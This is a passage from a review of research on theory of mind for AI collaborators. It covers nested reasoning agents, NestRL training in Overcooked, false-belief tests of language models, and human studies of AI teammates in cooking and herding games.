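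The method also takes the recipe as given. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when goals keep changing. In its example, two people are making a salad when an order for a burger arrives, and one says she will make the burger while the other finishes the salad. The paper proposes an agent that reassigns work by talking in the same way. Talking can quickly settle what might take many steps to infer, and it can convey a plan that nobody has started to act on.

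Bayesian Delegation learns about its partner only by observing what the partner does. An agent could instead act to find out more. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes a robot that steers the person towards situations in which their next move will reveal their goal, and compares it with Bayesian Delegation in a simulated kitchen. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* addresses the reverse problem of choosing an animated character's movements so that a viewer will infer the right goal. A robot could use the same calculation to make its intentions clear.

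Engineers can also use the inference step without the rest of the method. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a Bayesian filter estimates a teammate's role in a burrito kitchen, such as preparing the rice or serving. The filter passes this estimate to a language model instructed to avoid duplicating the teammate's work.

### I think that you think

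Ana has been treating Ben as someone with a job to do, but Ben is also watching her. If he is waiting to see which vegetable she takes, she can't learn from his hesitation which one he prefers. To understand why he is hesitating, she has to think about what he thinks she will do.

Researchers describe this nested reasoning in levels. A level-0 agent responds to the kitchen and doesn't model its partner. A level-1 agent models its partner as level 0 ("Ben is going for the tomato"). A level-2 agent models its partner as level 1 ("Ben is waiting to see what I do"). Level 2 therefore includes the second-order model that Ashktorab and colleagues want AI systems to have.

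Each added level multiplies the number of cases Ana has to consider. Suppose each cook could be doing any of five subtasks. If Ben ignores Ana, she has five possibilities to compare. If he chooses according to what he thinks she is doing, she has 25, because he could have made any of five guesses about her for each of his own five subtasks. One more level makes 125. She has to work out what Ben would do in every case, and do it again after each move. Even 125 is an underestimate, because Ben may be unsure what Ana is doing, and he could divide his belief among the five subtasks in infinitely many ways.

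The number of assignments also grows with team size. Two cooks with two subtasks have four possible assignments, but three cooks with six subtasks have 216.

Bayesian Delegation reduces computation by limiting how deeply each cook reasons about the others. When the cooks have different subtasks, Ana predicts Ben's movements as if everyone else, including her, were standing still. She can then step around him, but she doesn't consider that he may also be about to step around her.

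### Cheaper reasoning for fast-changing work

Computational demands matter most when partners have little time, as in fluid collaboration, where two players may meet at a narrow gap and have only a moment to decide who goes first. *Resonating Minds* (2021) treats a full theory of mind combined with optimal planning as too demanding for this kind of interaction. It examines how far artificial agents can get with a minimal form of coordination that they work out as they go.

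*Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* proposes keeping theory of mind but using only as much of it as the situation requires. The agent starts with a simple model of its partner and switches to a more computationally demanding one only when the partner does something surprising. For example, if the agent assumes that its partner knows the recipe, it only has to infer what she is trying to make. If she starts a burger with raw meat, as one player did in the study of human pairs, that model no longer predicts her behaviour well, and the agent can switch to one that allows for mistaken beliefs.

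The paper calls this *satisficing mentalizing*, after Herbert Simon's idea that people look for a good enough option instead of the best one. Pöppel and Kopp tested it in 2018 on recordings of people finding their way around. Switching between models was more accurate and more efficient than using a single model. However, the system only watched people and did not work with them.

The agent can also reduce computation by ignoring whatever doesn't affect its next decision. If it is about to fetch either tomatoes or onions, it needs to infer which of the two its partner is heading for, but not what she will do at the sink. In this *action-driven mentalizing*, the part of the system that plans the agent's actions determines what information is needed, and the part that models the partner infers only that.

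The proposed agent reasons at three levels, which are distinct from the levels of nesting. The lowest covers movement, such as who goes through the gap first. The middle level covers who is responsible for which task or piece of equipment, and the highest covers what the partner knows, prefers or feels. The agent updates the higher levels less often. Between updates, it only checks whether the partner is behaving as expected, and if she isn't, it spends more time working out why.

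The design also reuses the agent's own planning models to interpret its partner, much as some psychologists think people use their own motor systems to predict others. This saves work and makes the predictions easier to act on. But it could mislead the agent if its partner plans differently, and people often plan differently from machines. Switching models might help if one of the available models fits the person.

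In 2025 the team was still building its first agents to this design, so it is uncertain whether the parts will work together fast enough for a real game. The agent would have to notice that its simple model had failed, choose a better one and act on it before the soup burned.

### Learning to take the lead

Another option is to do most of the reasoning in advance. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can play millions of steps before it meets a new partner, then respond quickly because it has already learned what tends to work. The difficulty is finding the right partners for it to practise with.

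Two agents that learn together often develop habits that work only with each other. In *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partner, but only 19 per cent of the time with others. Training with partners who never change avoids this problem, but teaches the agent nothing about partners who adapt to it, as people do.

NestRL trains agents in stages to avoid both problems. Biswas and colleagues first wrote simple level-0 agents by hand, each of which always makes the same recipe, and trained level-1 agents to work with them. Then they stopped training the level-1 agents and trained a level-2 agent to work with them. The level-1 agents could still adapt during a game, but they could no longer develop new habits together with the level-2 agent.

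The agents play a version of *Overcooked* in which two cooks on opposite sides of a counter have to make one of several dishes. Every dish needs an ingredient from each side, so the cooks fail if they choose different recipes. They can't communicate, and they play several games in a row with the same partner.

The level-1 agents learned to wait before choosing a recipe, committing after their partner in 85.5 per cent of games in one version of the task and 94 per cent in another. A level-0 partner makes its one recipe whatever happens, so a level-1 agent does best by finding out which recipe that is and then joining in.

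But an agent whose partner waits like this shouldn't wait too. If each cook waits to see what the other will do, they run out of time. If one picks up a carrot, the other knows what to make. The level-2 agent learned to go first, committing before its partner in 79.6 per cent of games in the first version and 88.1 per cent in the second. Nobody programmed either agent to lead or follow. An agent does best to follow a partner that won't change and to lead one that is waiting to follow.

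Agents trained only with level-0 partners had learned to follow. When Biswas and colleagues paired them with the waiting level-1 agents, they committed first in only 23 to 46 per cent of games, and the pairs often got stuck. Training with adaptive partners raised the success rate for all six types of agent tested. NestRL's rose from 63 to 82 per cent, and another's from 35 to 92. The improvement therefore came mainly from the training partners rather than any particular agent design.

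It is less clear how much leading helped within a game. Pairs did about equally well whether or not the level-2 agent had committed first. But this comparison leaves out games in which nobody put a recipe together, which is where two hesitant cooks would have got stuck. So we can't tell from it how many failures the level-2 agent prevented by starting.

### Does the agent reason about its partner?

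Biswas and colleagues describe the level-2 agent as having learned second-order theory of mind. The agent chooses actions from a neural network's summary of the games so far. It doesn't calculate what its partner believes, as Bayesian Delegation does for subtasks. This could amount to reasoning about the partner, or the agent could have learned a simple rule, such as "choose a recipe quickly and stick to it". In the first version of the task, every partner could make every dish, so such a rule would work well.

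The second version is a better test because each partner could make only two of six dishes, and the agent had to find out which. The agent often picked up one ingredient and held it while waiting for a reaction. Partners took a median of 12 steps to pick up something they could use when the agent's ingredient suited them, and 29 steps when it didn't. In 61 per cent of the games where the ingredient was wrong, the agent switched to something the partner could use.

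Switching ingredients, which looks like probing, saved fewer than two games in a hundred by a rough calculation. The agent's first ingredient suited the partner 87 per cent of the time, probably because the agent remembered earlier games with the same partner. When the first ingredient didn't suit the partner and the agent switched, the pair succeeded only 21 per cent of the time.

The NestRL agent still succeeded in 77 per cent of games in this version, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for other agents trained only with level-0 partners. GPT-6.1, a language model with no training on the task, succeeded in 33 per cent, down from 89 per cent when its partners could make every dish. So the simple rule isn't enough here, and the NestRL agent had learned to take account of what its partner could do. That is functional theory of mind in Riemer's sense, whether or not the network represents the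 partner's beliefs.

A designer can inspect the beliefs of an agent that uses Bayesian Delegation. If Ana takes the wrong vegetable, the designer can look up what she thought Ben was doing. Bayesian Delegation also needs no practice with other agents beforehand. NestRL can respond to a partner who adapts, but its designers have to infer what it has learned by observing its behavior.

### Did people follow?

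All the figures for who committed first come from games with artificial partners. Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people recruited online, who played two rounds of five games with it and two with PACE, an agent trained to recognise which kind of partner it is playing with. The people delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52 per cent with PACE. (The first figure matches the share of games in which the level-2 agent committed first, but this is a coincidence.)

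The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because there were so few participants. A rough calculation from the published test gives a range of 4 to 51 percentage points. Participants' results also improved over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. They felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive.

Biswas and colleagues don't report who committed first in these games, so the people may have followed NestRL's lead, or NestRL may have adapted to theirs. The improvement over a round is consistent with both explanations. Recording when each player first picked up an ingredient would help show which happened.

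The participants also had little reason to mind being led. They earned a bonus for rounds in which they delivered every dish, and it made no difference to them whether they served potato and broccoli or tomato and carrot. Someone cooking dinner at home usually does care, and would be annoyed if an assistant had already started on the broccoli when they wanted something else. Biswas and colleagues plan to study partners who have a preference the agent can't see.

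## Can language models reason about a partner well enough to work with one?

Researchers built most of the kitchen agents for a single game. A language model, by contrast, can do many kinds of work without special training, and people can talk to it, so it is an obvious candidate for a partner. Leading models now answer simple questions about other people's beliefs almost perfectly. They are less reliable at keeping track of what a partner knows during a task and acting on it, although at least one has done better than people on a test of this.

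### Passing the false-belief test

Michal Kosinski tested models on forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. An assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote the tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with adults on a wider set of tests. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did better than the adults at understanding irony, hints and strange stories, but not at recognising a faux pas.

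Small changes to the stories could undo this success. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she believed the label. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models reason about false beliefs whenever a story looks like a false-belief test, even if nobody in it is mistaken. Adults sometimes fail altered versions too. Later, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for difficult stories, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on some of them.

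Newer models do much better on the simple versions. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. People who know where the object is tend to let this influence their estimates, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave the correct container a probability of about 100 per cent in every condition, while GPT-4o gave it between 43 and 77 per cent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so later models probably do at least as well on a test this simple.

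### How do models solve these tests?

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, but researchers can examine the internal activity of models whose weights are public. *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), opens with a survey of early work of this kind. Researchers could read a character's belief from this activity. Altering the activity also changed how well the model answered, which suggests the model was using the information.

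*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces the process in two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, she sees it move. Both models contain *attention heads*, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers ran a model on both stories, copied the output of one head from the first run into the second, measured how far the answer shifted, and repeated this for every head.

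In Qwen, one group of heads, in layers 29 to 35 of 48, signalled whether Alice's belief still matched reality. A largely separate group in later layers then retrieved the location. Mostly the same heads were active for a story about a photograph taken before the truck moved, and for Python code in which one list was an old copy of another. When the team added the internal signal for an outdated photograph while the model processed a story about Alice, the answer shifted slightly more than when they added the signal from other belief stories.

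These models therefore seem to detect that a record is out of date, whether the record is a belief, a photograph or a list. People may detect this differently, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But a general mechanism could still be useful in a partner, because someone who left the room before the plan changed also has an outdated record.

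It would be less useful for working out what a partner wants. Sahin and colleagues also used simple stories with a single change. They don't rule out other mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they didn't test whether the same heads matter when a model has to choose an action.

### Keeping track of what a partner knows

People working together don't stop after each event to ask what their partner believes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested whether models could track partners' beliefs through a conversation. They used recordings of six pairs of people on a search task. In each pair, a *searcher* walked through a building looking for coloured boxes while a *director* elsewhere guided them by voice, using a map that was partly wrong.

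Three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small version of Gemma) read the transcripts, which contained 1,142 utterances. After each utterance they recorded any change in what the two people believed, wanted and had agreed to do, and in what each thought the other believed. A pair of students did the same from the dialogue alone. Annotators who could also watch video from the searcher's headcam produced the answer key.

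A language model then compared each record with the key and sorted the mismatches into three types. A *contradiction* directly conflicts with the key, an *omission* is a missing update, and an *unsupported belief* is one that the key neither confirms nor rules out. The table shows the published counts summed over all six conversations.

| Record made by | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | Other false beliefs | Total |
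|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| Students | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |

All three models added more unsupported beliefs than the students did. For example, when a director said "uh" while describing a cubicle, o3-mini recorded a new goal of confirming the surroundings. After a searcher said only "yes", Gemma added a belief about the room's layout that was not in the key. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that models have particular trouble with spatial references and hesitations in speech, but they give only a few examples.

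Making an unsupported assumption about what a partner knows can do more harm than making none. An assistant that wrongly assumes the searcher has seen a box might not mention it, but one that has recorded nothing could still ask.

o3-mini and Gemma probably did better than the students in the totals only because of how the records were judged. Each model judged its own record, and Claude judged the students'. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' work on the first conversation by hand. Only 52 per cent of the mismatches Claude found in the students' record were real, compared with 88 per cent of those o3-mini found in its own. Counting only the real mismatches leaves 98 for the students, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. This ranking is still uncertain, because the check doesn't count mismatches that the judges missed.

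The students still made many mistakes, partly because the searchers didn't mention everything they saw. A model that could watch the video might do much better than one that reads a transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz did not try this, and the models they used date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

### Working out what an instruction means

People often leave things out of an instruction because they trust a partner to fill them in. Saad and colleagues tested this with a game in which a person has to reach a gem behind locked doors and an agent can fetch keys. In one scenario, the person walks up to a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so a helpful agent brings two keys.

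The team wrote 20 scenarios. The instruction was clear in eight, incomplete in six and ambiguous in six. The team tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B on them with two prompts. The basic prompt contained essentially the same information that 52 students received, including two worked scenarios. The fuller prompt had extra rules, such as to infer from the person's movements which gem they wanted, and seven worked examples with the reasoning spelled out.

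| Agent | Prompt | Identified the goal | Gave the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Fuller | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Basic | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fuller | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Basic | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Fuller | 30% | 30% |
| Students | Same information as the basic prompt | 80% | 71% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as people when given the fuller prompt. But that prompt included seven worked examples that the students did not get, and the examples might have improved the students' performance too. With the same information as the students, GPT-4o identified the goal only half the time. The study also used few scenarios, so the lead GPT-4o had over the students when given the fuller prompt amounts to about one scenario.

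With the basic prompt, models often took instructions too literally. When the person asked for help with a red door, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 tended to treat that door as the only task and ignore a blue door that was also in the way. In the scenario with two red doors, DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the other. The students had the most trouble when there were two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. Some went after the locked key, even though the person was already going to get the blue key. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 handled this scenario correctly with the fuller prompt.

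The models also had to decide whether each instruction was clear. The published scores imply that GPT-4o labeled all 20 instructions unclear with the basic prompt, and mislabeled five of the eight clear ones with the fuller prompt. An assistant that made these errors and asked about every instruction it labeled unclear would soon annoy its user.

The person in this game was simulated and could not react to the agent's plan. A real partner who received the wrong key would probably say so, and the agent could then correct its mistake. The test therefore measures how good a model's first guess is, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences or when the partner won't see the result for hours.

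### Using a belief to choose an action

Riemer and colleagues argued that most tests measure literal theory of mind, but a partner needs functional theory of mind. *SimpleToM* (2024) found a large gap between the two in the leading models of its time. The models could say what a character in a short story knew, but were much worse at using this to predict or judge the character's behaviour.

*EnactToM* tests newer models, including GPT-5.4, for the same gap by having small teams of agents do household tasks. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. At the end of a task, the agents answer questions about what their partners know. On the hard tasks, the models answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average but completed only about 5 per cent of the tasks. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts.

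The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to agents mishandling differences in what each of them knew. In one, an agent knew which cabinet an object belonged on, but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammates who needed to know. The researchers had kept only tasks that agents could complete when they shared all the information, so difficulty moving around the house is unlikely to explain these failures. *ToMAS* (2026) cautions that agents can also fail to coordinate because of their tools or the rules for sending messages.

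The gap also depends heavily on which tasks the researchers count. The program that wrote the tasks worked mainly from examples that models had failed to complete, which partly explains the low completion rates. On the standard tasks, the models averaged about 19 per cent on both the questions and task completion, and Gemini-Pro scored higher on completion (39 per cent) than on the questions (28 per cent). The models also answered better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, which suggests that the questions were not equally difficult.

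Models seem to have particular trouble allowing for what a partner does not know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) paired agents running on the same model, gave each agent a profession, and showed each pair a list of four words. Without communicating, each agent had to choose the word its partner would choose. Suppose one is a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "basil" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "basil" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows both professions, the chef should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think about cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "time", which is unrelated to either profession.

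Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, made that choice in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when just one player knew both professions. That player often chose a word from its own profession, or one that suited both, as if its partner knew as much as it did. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew.

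The expected answer in this last situation is debatable, because a chef who sees "spade" on the list might reasonably guess that the partner is a gardener. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage.

### Do models need a reminder to think about their partner?

Prompting a model to consider the other player often improves its results. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this as evidence that models can reason about the other player but don't do so spontaneously. Another possibility is that they represent other people's beliefs but don't use them when choosing actions.

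*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt in a competitive game. An employee decides whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The model played the employee, and in some games it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Predicting first raised the scores of all three models that played both with and without this step. GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points a round, about as many as people earned.

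But better predictions may not be why the prompt raised earnings. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with it, although it predicted the employer's choice less accurately than a coin toss. Players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so the prompt might have helped partly by making the models harder to predict. Being unpredictable is useful against an opponent, but a partner usually needs to be predictable.

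GPT-5 did not need such a prompt. It did about as well as people in the employee's role, and better than people at rock, paper, scissors against opponents who reasoned at different depths. Sohail and colleagues found that it adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit the opponent. A collaborator also has to adjust this way, because a partner who is waiting to be led needs different treatment from one who has already decided what to do.

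### Does a good score predict a good partner?

A written test would be an easy way to choose a partner if models that answered questions correctly also acted correctly. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether they do by giving models two versions of the same tasks. In one version, the model has to make someone believe something by moving people and objects. For example, to make Sally believe that a marble is still in the basket, it has to send her out of the room before moving the marble. In the other version, the model reads a story in which this has already happened and answers questions about it.

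The table shows how often each model succeeded on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass the written version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

| Model | Answered the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models scored similarly on the questions, but their performance varied widely when they had to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst at acting. Someone choosing a partner by the written test would have passed over GPT-5, the only model that did better than the 40 people who tried the acting version.

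GPT-5's wrong answers also did little to predict which tasks it would fail. It succeeded at 73 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong, compared with 82 per cent of the others. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems posed as tasks. If so, a written test could underestimate a newer model as well as overestimate an older one.

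Written tests also make the task easier for the model, because the story contains everything relevant and the question specifies whose belief to consider. A working partner has to notice, without being asked, that someone has missed something, and then decide whether it matters enough to mention.

Slater's acting tasks come closer to this, but they still specify which beliefs the model must bring about, and the characters go wherever it sends them. GPT-5's success rate also varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's, so a good result in one workplace might not hold in another.

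Partners who make their own choices are harder to work with. In the NestRL cooking game, GPT-6.1, a newer model than any in Slater's study, usually failed when it had to watch its partner to learn which dishes the partner could make, although a human colleague would probably tell it.

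## Do people work better with an AI that models them?

People sometimes do better with an AI partner that takes account of how they behave, but it is often hard to tell why. The partner may be adjusting to the person, easier to predict, or just better at the task. In one of the clearest tests, people felt slightly better understood by an agent that modelled them but did not score more points with it.

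### Practising with people in mind

By 2019, AI systems had beaten human experts at games such as Go by practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this method would not produce good teammates, because an agent trained only with copies of itself plans as if everyone plays as well as it does. That assumption is safe with an opponent but not with a partner. In one of their examples, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 when an opponent makes a mistake, but plans for 8 points and gets 1 when a partner does.

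They tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, which many later experiments have also used. One agent practised only with copies of itself, and another only with a population of agents that were also learning. For a third agent, the team recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen, trained a neural network to imitate the players, and had the agent practise with that network.

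Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the rest. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant.

Carroll and colleagues also offer some observations, which they call speculative, about how the agents behaved. In one kitchen, agents that had practised with copies of themselves used only the top pot, and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents that had never met human play usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The third agent could both lead and follow. It kept to the shorter path when fetching soup but adapted to the person's route when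 carrying onions.

This agent had learned what people tend to do in that kitchen, but it had no model of the particular person it was playing with and did not revise what it had learned during a game. The experiment therefore supports designing agents around human habits, but provides little evidence on whether an agent should work out what its partner is thinking.

The advantage was also smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them. For example, the agents trained without human play always took the same route after picking up a soup, even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to get out of the way.

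### Do the practice partners have to be human?

The imitation behaved more randomly than the self-trained agents, so practising with it may have helped the third agent simply by exposing it to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agent that practised with a population did poorly with people, even though it should also have been used to variety. But agents that learn together can end up playing much alike, so the population may not have provided much variety.

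Later results make this explanation more plausible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent that had learned to work with partners who follow deliberately different conventions. Twenty-five people played with it and three other agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only agent with which people scored significantly above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner, though the difference only just reached significance.

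Practice partners also have to differ in their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent cooking with a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The agent had practised with varied partners, but they pursued onion soup, which scored best. It ignored what the person was doing and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. An agent could have avoided this by inferring the person's preference or by practising with partners that liked tomatoes.

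Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, created practice partners with some human physical limits. In the task, two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The practice partners react after a delay of about 140 to 190 milliseconds and miss small changes in speed and tilt.

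The limits made the practice partners play more like people. Twenty people who played alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second on average, compared with 1.62 for the practice partners and 6.12 for agents without the limits. But when paired with unfamiliar artificial partners, agents trained with these practice partners did only as well as agents trained with the best of the other methods. Simmons and colleagues have not yet tested any of the agents with human teammates. They plan to do so with 100 people, which will also show whether the agents that do best with artificial partners do best with people, as researchers in this field often assume.

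### An agent that takes notes on its partner

Other agents model the person during the game. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested one based on the language model GPT-4o mini. Yin and colleagues cite this experiment when they question whether an AI partner needs theory of mind.

A person and the agent made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles. A lettuce burger earned 15 points, a beef burger 20, and a burger with both 25. The penalty for missing an order or serving the wrong item was 10 points. Beef left too long in the pan started a fire. Because the burgers share ingredients, a player who sees their partner pick up bread can't tell which burger the partner is making.

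The agent's theory of mind was a separate module that the researchers could switch off. Every 75 time steps, it fed the language model a record of the game and had it generate a short note on the person's habits and how the agent should adjust. The rest of the agent used the note to choose actions and write messages. In one note, the model wrote that the player went for the most urgent orders and liked to start with the ingredients, especially bread, and that the agent should align its actions with this focus. That advice is vague, and an agent that followed it too literally might duplicate the player's work.

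Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people at a university and kept the data from 68. They randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in who could send messages: both partners, only the agent, only the person, or neither. Each person played three games with the module on and three with it off. Participants knew there were two agents, in different colours, but not how the agents differed. The table shows the average of each person's best score with each agent.

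| Who could send messages | People | Theory of mind off | Theory of mind on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. Averaged over all 68 people, the best score was about 171 points with either agent. Using only the best of three games reduces the influence of accidents, but it could also hide a benefit if the module mainly prevented bad games. Zhang and colleagues say the module reduced failures such as fires and missed orders, but in their main results, they compare failures only between the communication groups.

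After each game, participants rated the statement "I feel the agent understands me". They agreed with it more when the module was on, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small difference. They also agreed slightly more that they understood the agent. The module's effects on perception and performance therefore differed, but only slightly. At the end, most participants said they had noticed a difference between the agents, but Zhang and colleagues report that they could not accurately identify which one understood people better.

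The feeling of being understood seems to have come mostly from the agent's actions. Participants said the agent understood them when it complemented what they were doing instead of repeating it. The module also raised the agent's share of the work by about two percentage points. So people may have been responding to an improvement in coordination that was too small to affect the score.

Groups scored highest when neither partner could send messages and lowest when both could. Participants said that sending messages added to their workload because they had to click a button with the mouse while steering with the keyboard. But most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, so the time spent clicking can't explain much of the difference. Reading messages may have been a bigger distraction. Some participants also noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions,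 which would make the agent harder to predict.

### Why didn't the scores improve?

The module did seem to help when the partner was a simple rule-based program. In ten games, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this improvement significant, but a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a t value of about 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance. If the improvement is real, it may have disappeared with people because they adapted to whichever agent they had. A rule-based partner can't adapt, so the agent has to do all the adjusting.

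The agent was also fairly competent without the module. Both versions started from the same hand-written rules, which had the agent work on the order with the least time left. The module produced only about six notes in a game of 500 time steps, and none in the first 75. Notes this infrequent can describe someone's habits but can't help the agent decide who should go first in a narrow aisle.

There was also little for the agent to infer. Both players could see the whole kitchen, each other's actions and every order, so the person's plans were the main thing hidden from the agent. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that theory of mind is useful only when people have different information. He also cites simulations of negotiation in which reasoning about what the other side thinks helped in unpredictable situations but hurt in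 simpler ones. His own model is theoretical and still needs testing, but the burger kitchen looks like a case where modelling the person would add little.

Predicting people did help the agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, described earlier. The version that acted on its predictions had the highest average scores with human players. That agent predicted what the person would do next, whereas Zhang's module mostly described the person's general tendencies. This difference could explain the different results, though the agents and kitchens also differed in other ways.

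### A larger effect from a weaker comparison

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit. Its agent combines a small language model, which makes quick decisions, with a slower system that uses GPT-4o to reason about the person. The slower system first infers what the person knows about the recipes and tools. From this it infers how they like to work, such as making whole dishes alone or sharing the steps, and then what they intend to do next.

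In one experiment, a human player worked with the agent in three versions of *Overcooked*, five times in each. The experiment compared the agent with HLAgent, an earlier agent that also pairs a fast language model with a slow one. The table shows the average scores.

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| Without theory of mind | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

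Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to theory of mind. Without it, the agent repeated tasks, blocked the person's route and let food burn. But the theory-of-mind module is also the slower system, so removing it seems to leave the small model to make decisions without the larger one. The module's prompts also contained information about ingredients, orders and tools. The full agent may therefore have done better largely because it was more competent at cooking.

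HLAgent is probably a fairer comparison, because it could function reasonably well without the module. The full agent beat it by 22, 41 and 17 points. The largest gain was in the kitchen with a narrow passage, where predicting the other player's movements should be most useful. But the two agents differ in more than theory of mind.

The human player also followed a fixed strategy, which makes the games easier to compare but removes the adaptation that may have hidden differences between agents in other experiments. A person free to change strategy might have learned to work around the weaker agent, or been harder for the stronger one to predict.

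### Are human-like partners easier to work with?

An agent could also help by behaving as people expect, without modelling its partner's mind. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that moved the same way but chose their targets differently. In a herding game, a person and an agent had to drive three to five virtual cows into a circle in the middle of a field. The cows moved away when either herder came within ten metres.

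One agent used rules derived from how people choose targets. It favoured cows near it and far from its partner, which divides the work without reasoning about the partner's beliefs. A second agent learned by practising with copies of itself. The third, which the researchers call human-sensitive, practised with the rule-based agent. Sixty-two students each worked with one of the three.

The researchers scored each agent on how closely its choices and paths matched those of people in an earlier experiment. The rule-based agent was the most human-like, followed by the human-sensitive agent and then the self-trained one. This ranking is largely expected, since the rules came from watching people. It doesn't show that the rule-based agent was the best partner, because the experiment didn't measure how quickly each team finished or what participants thought of their agent.

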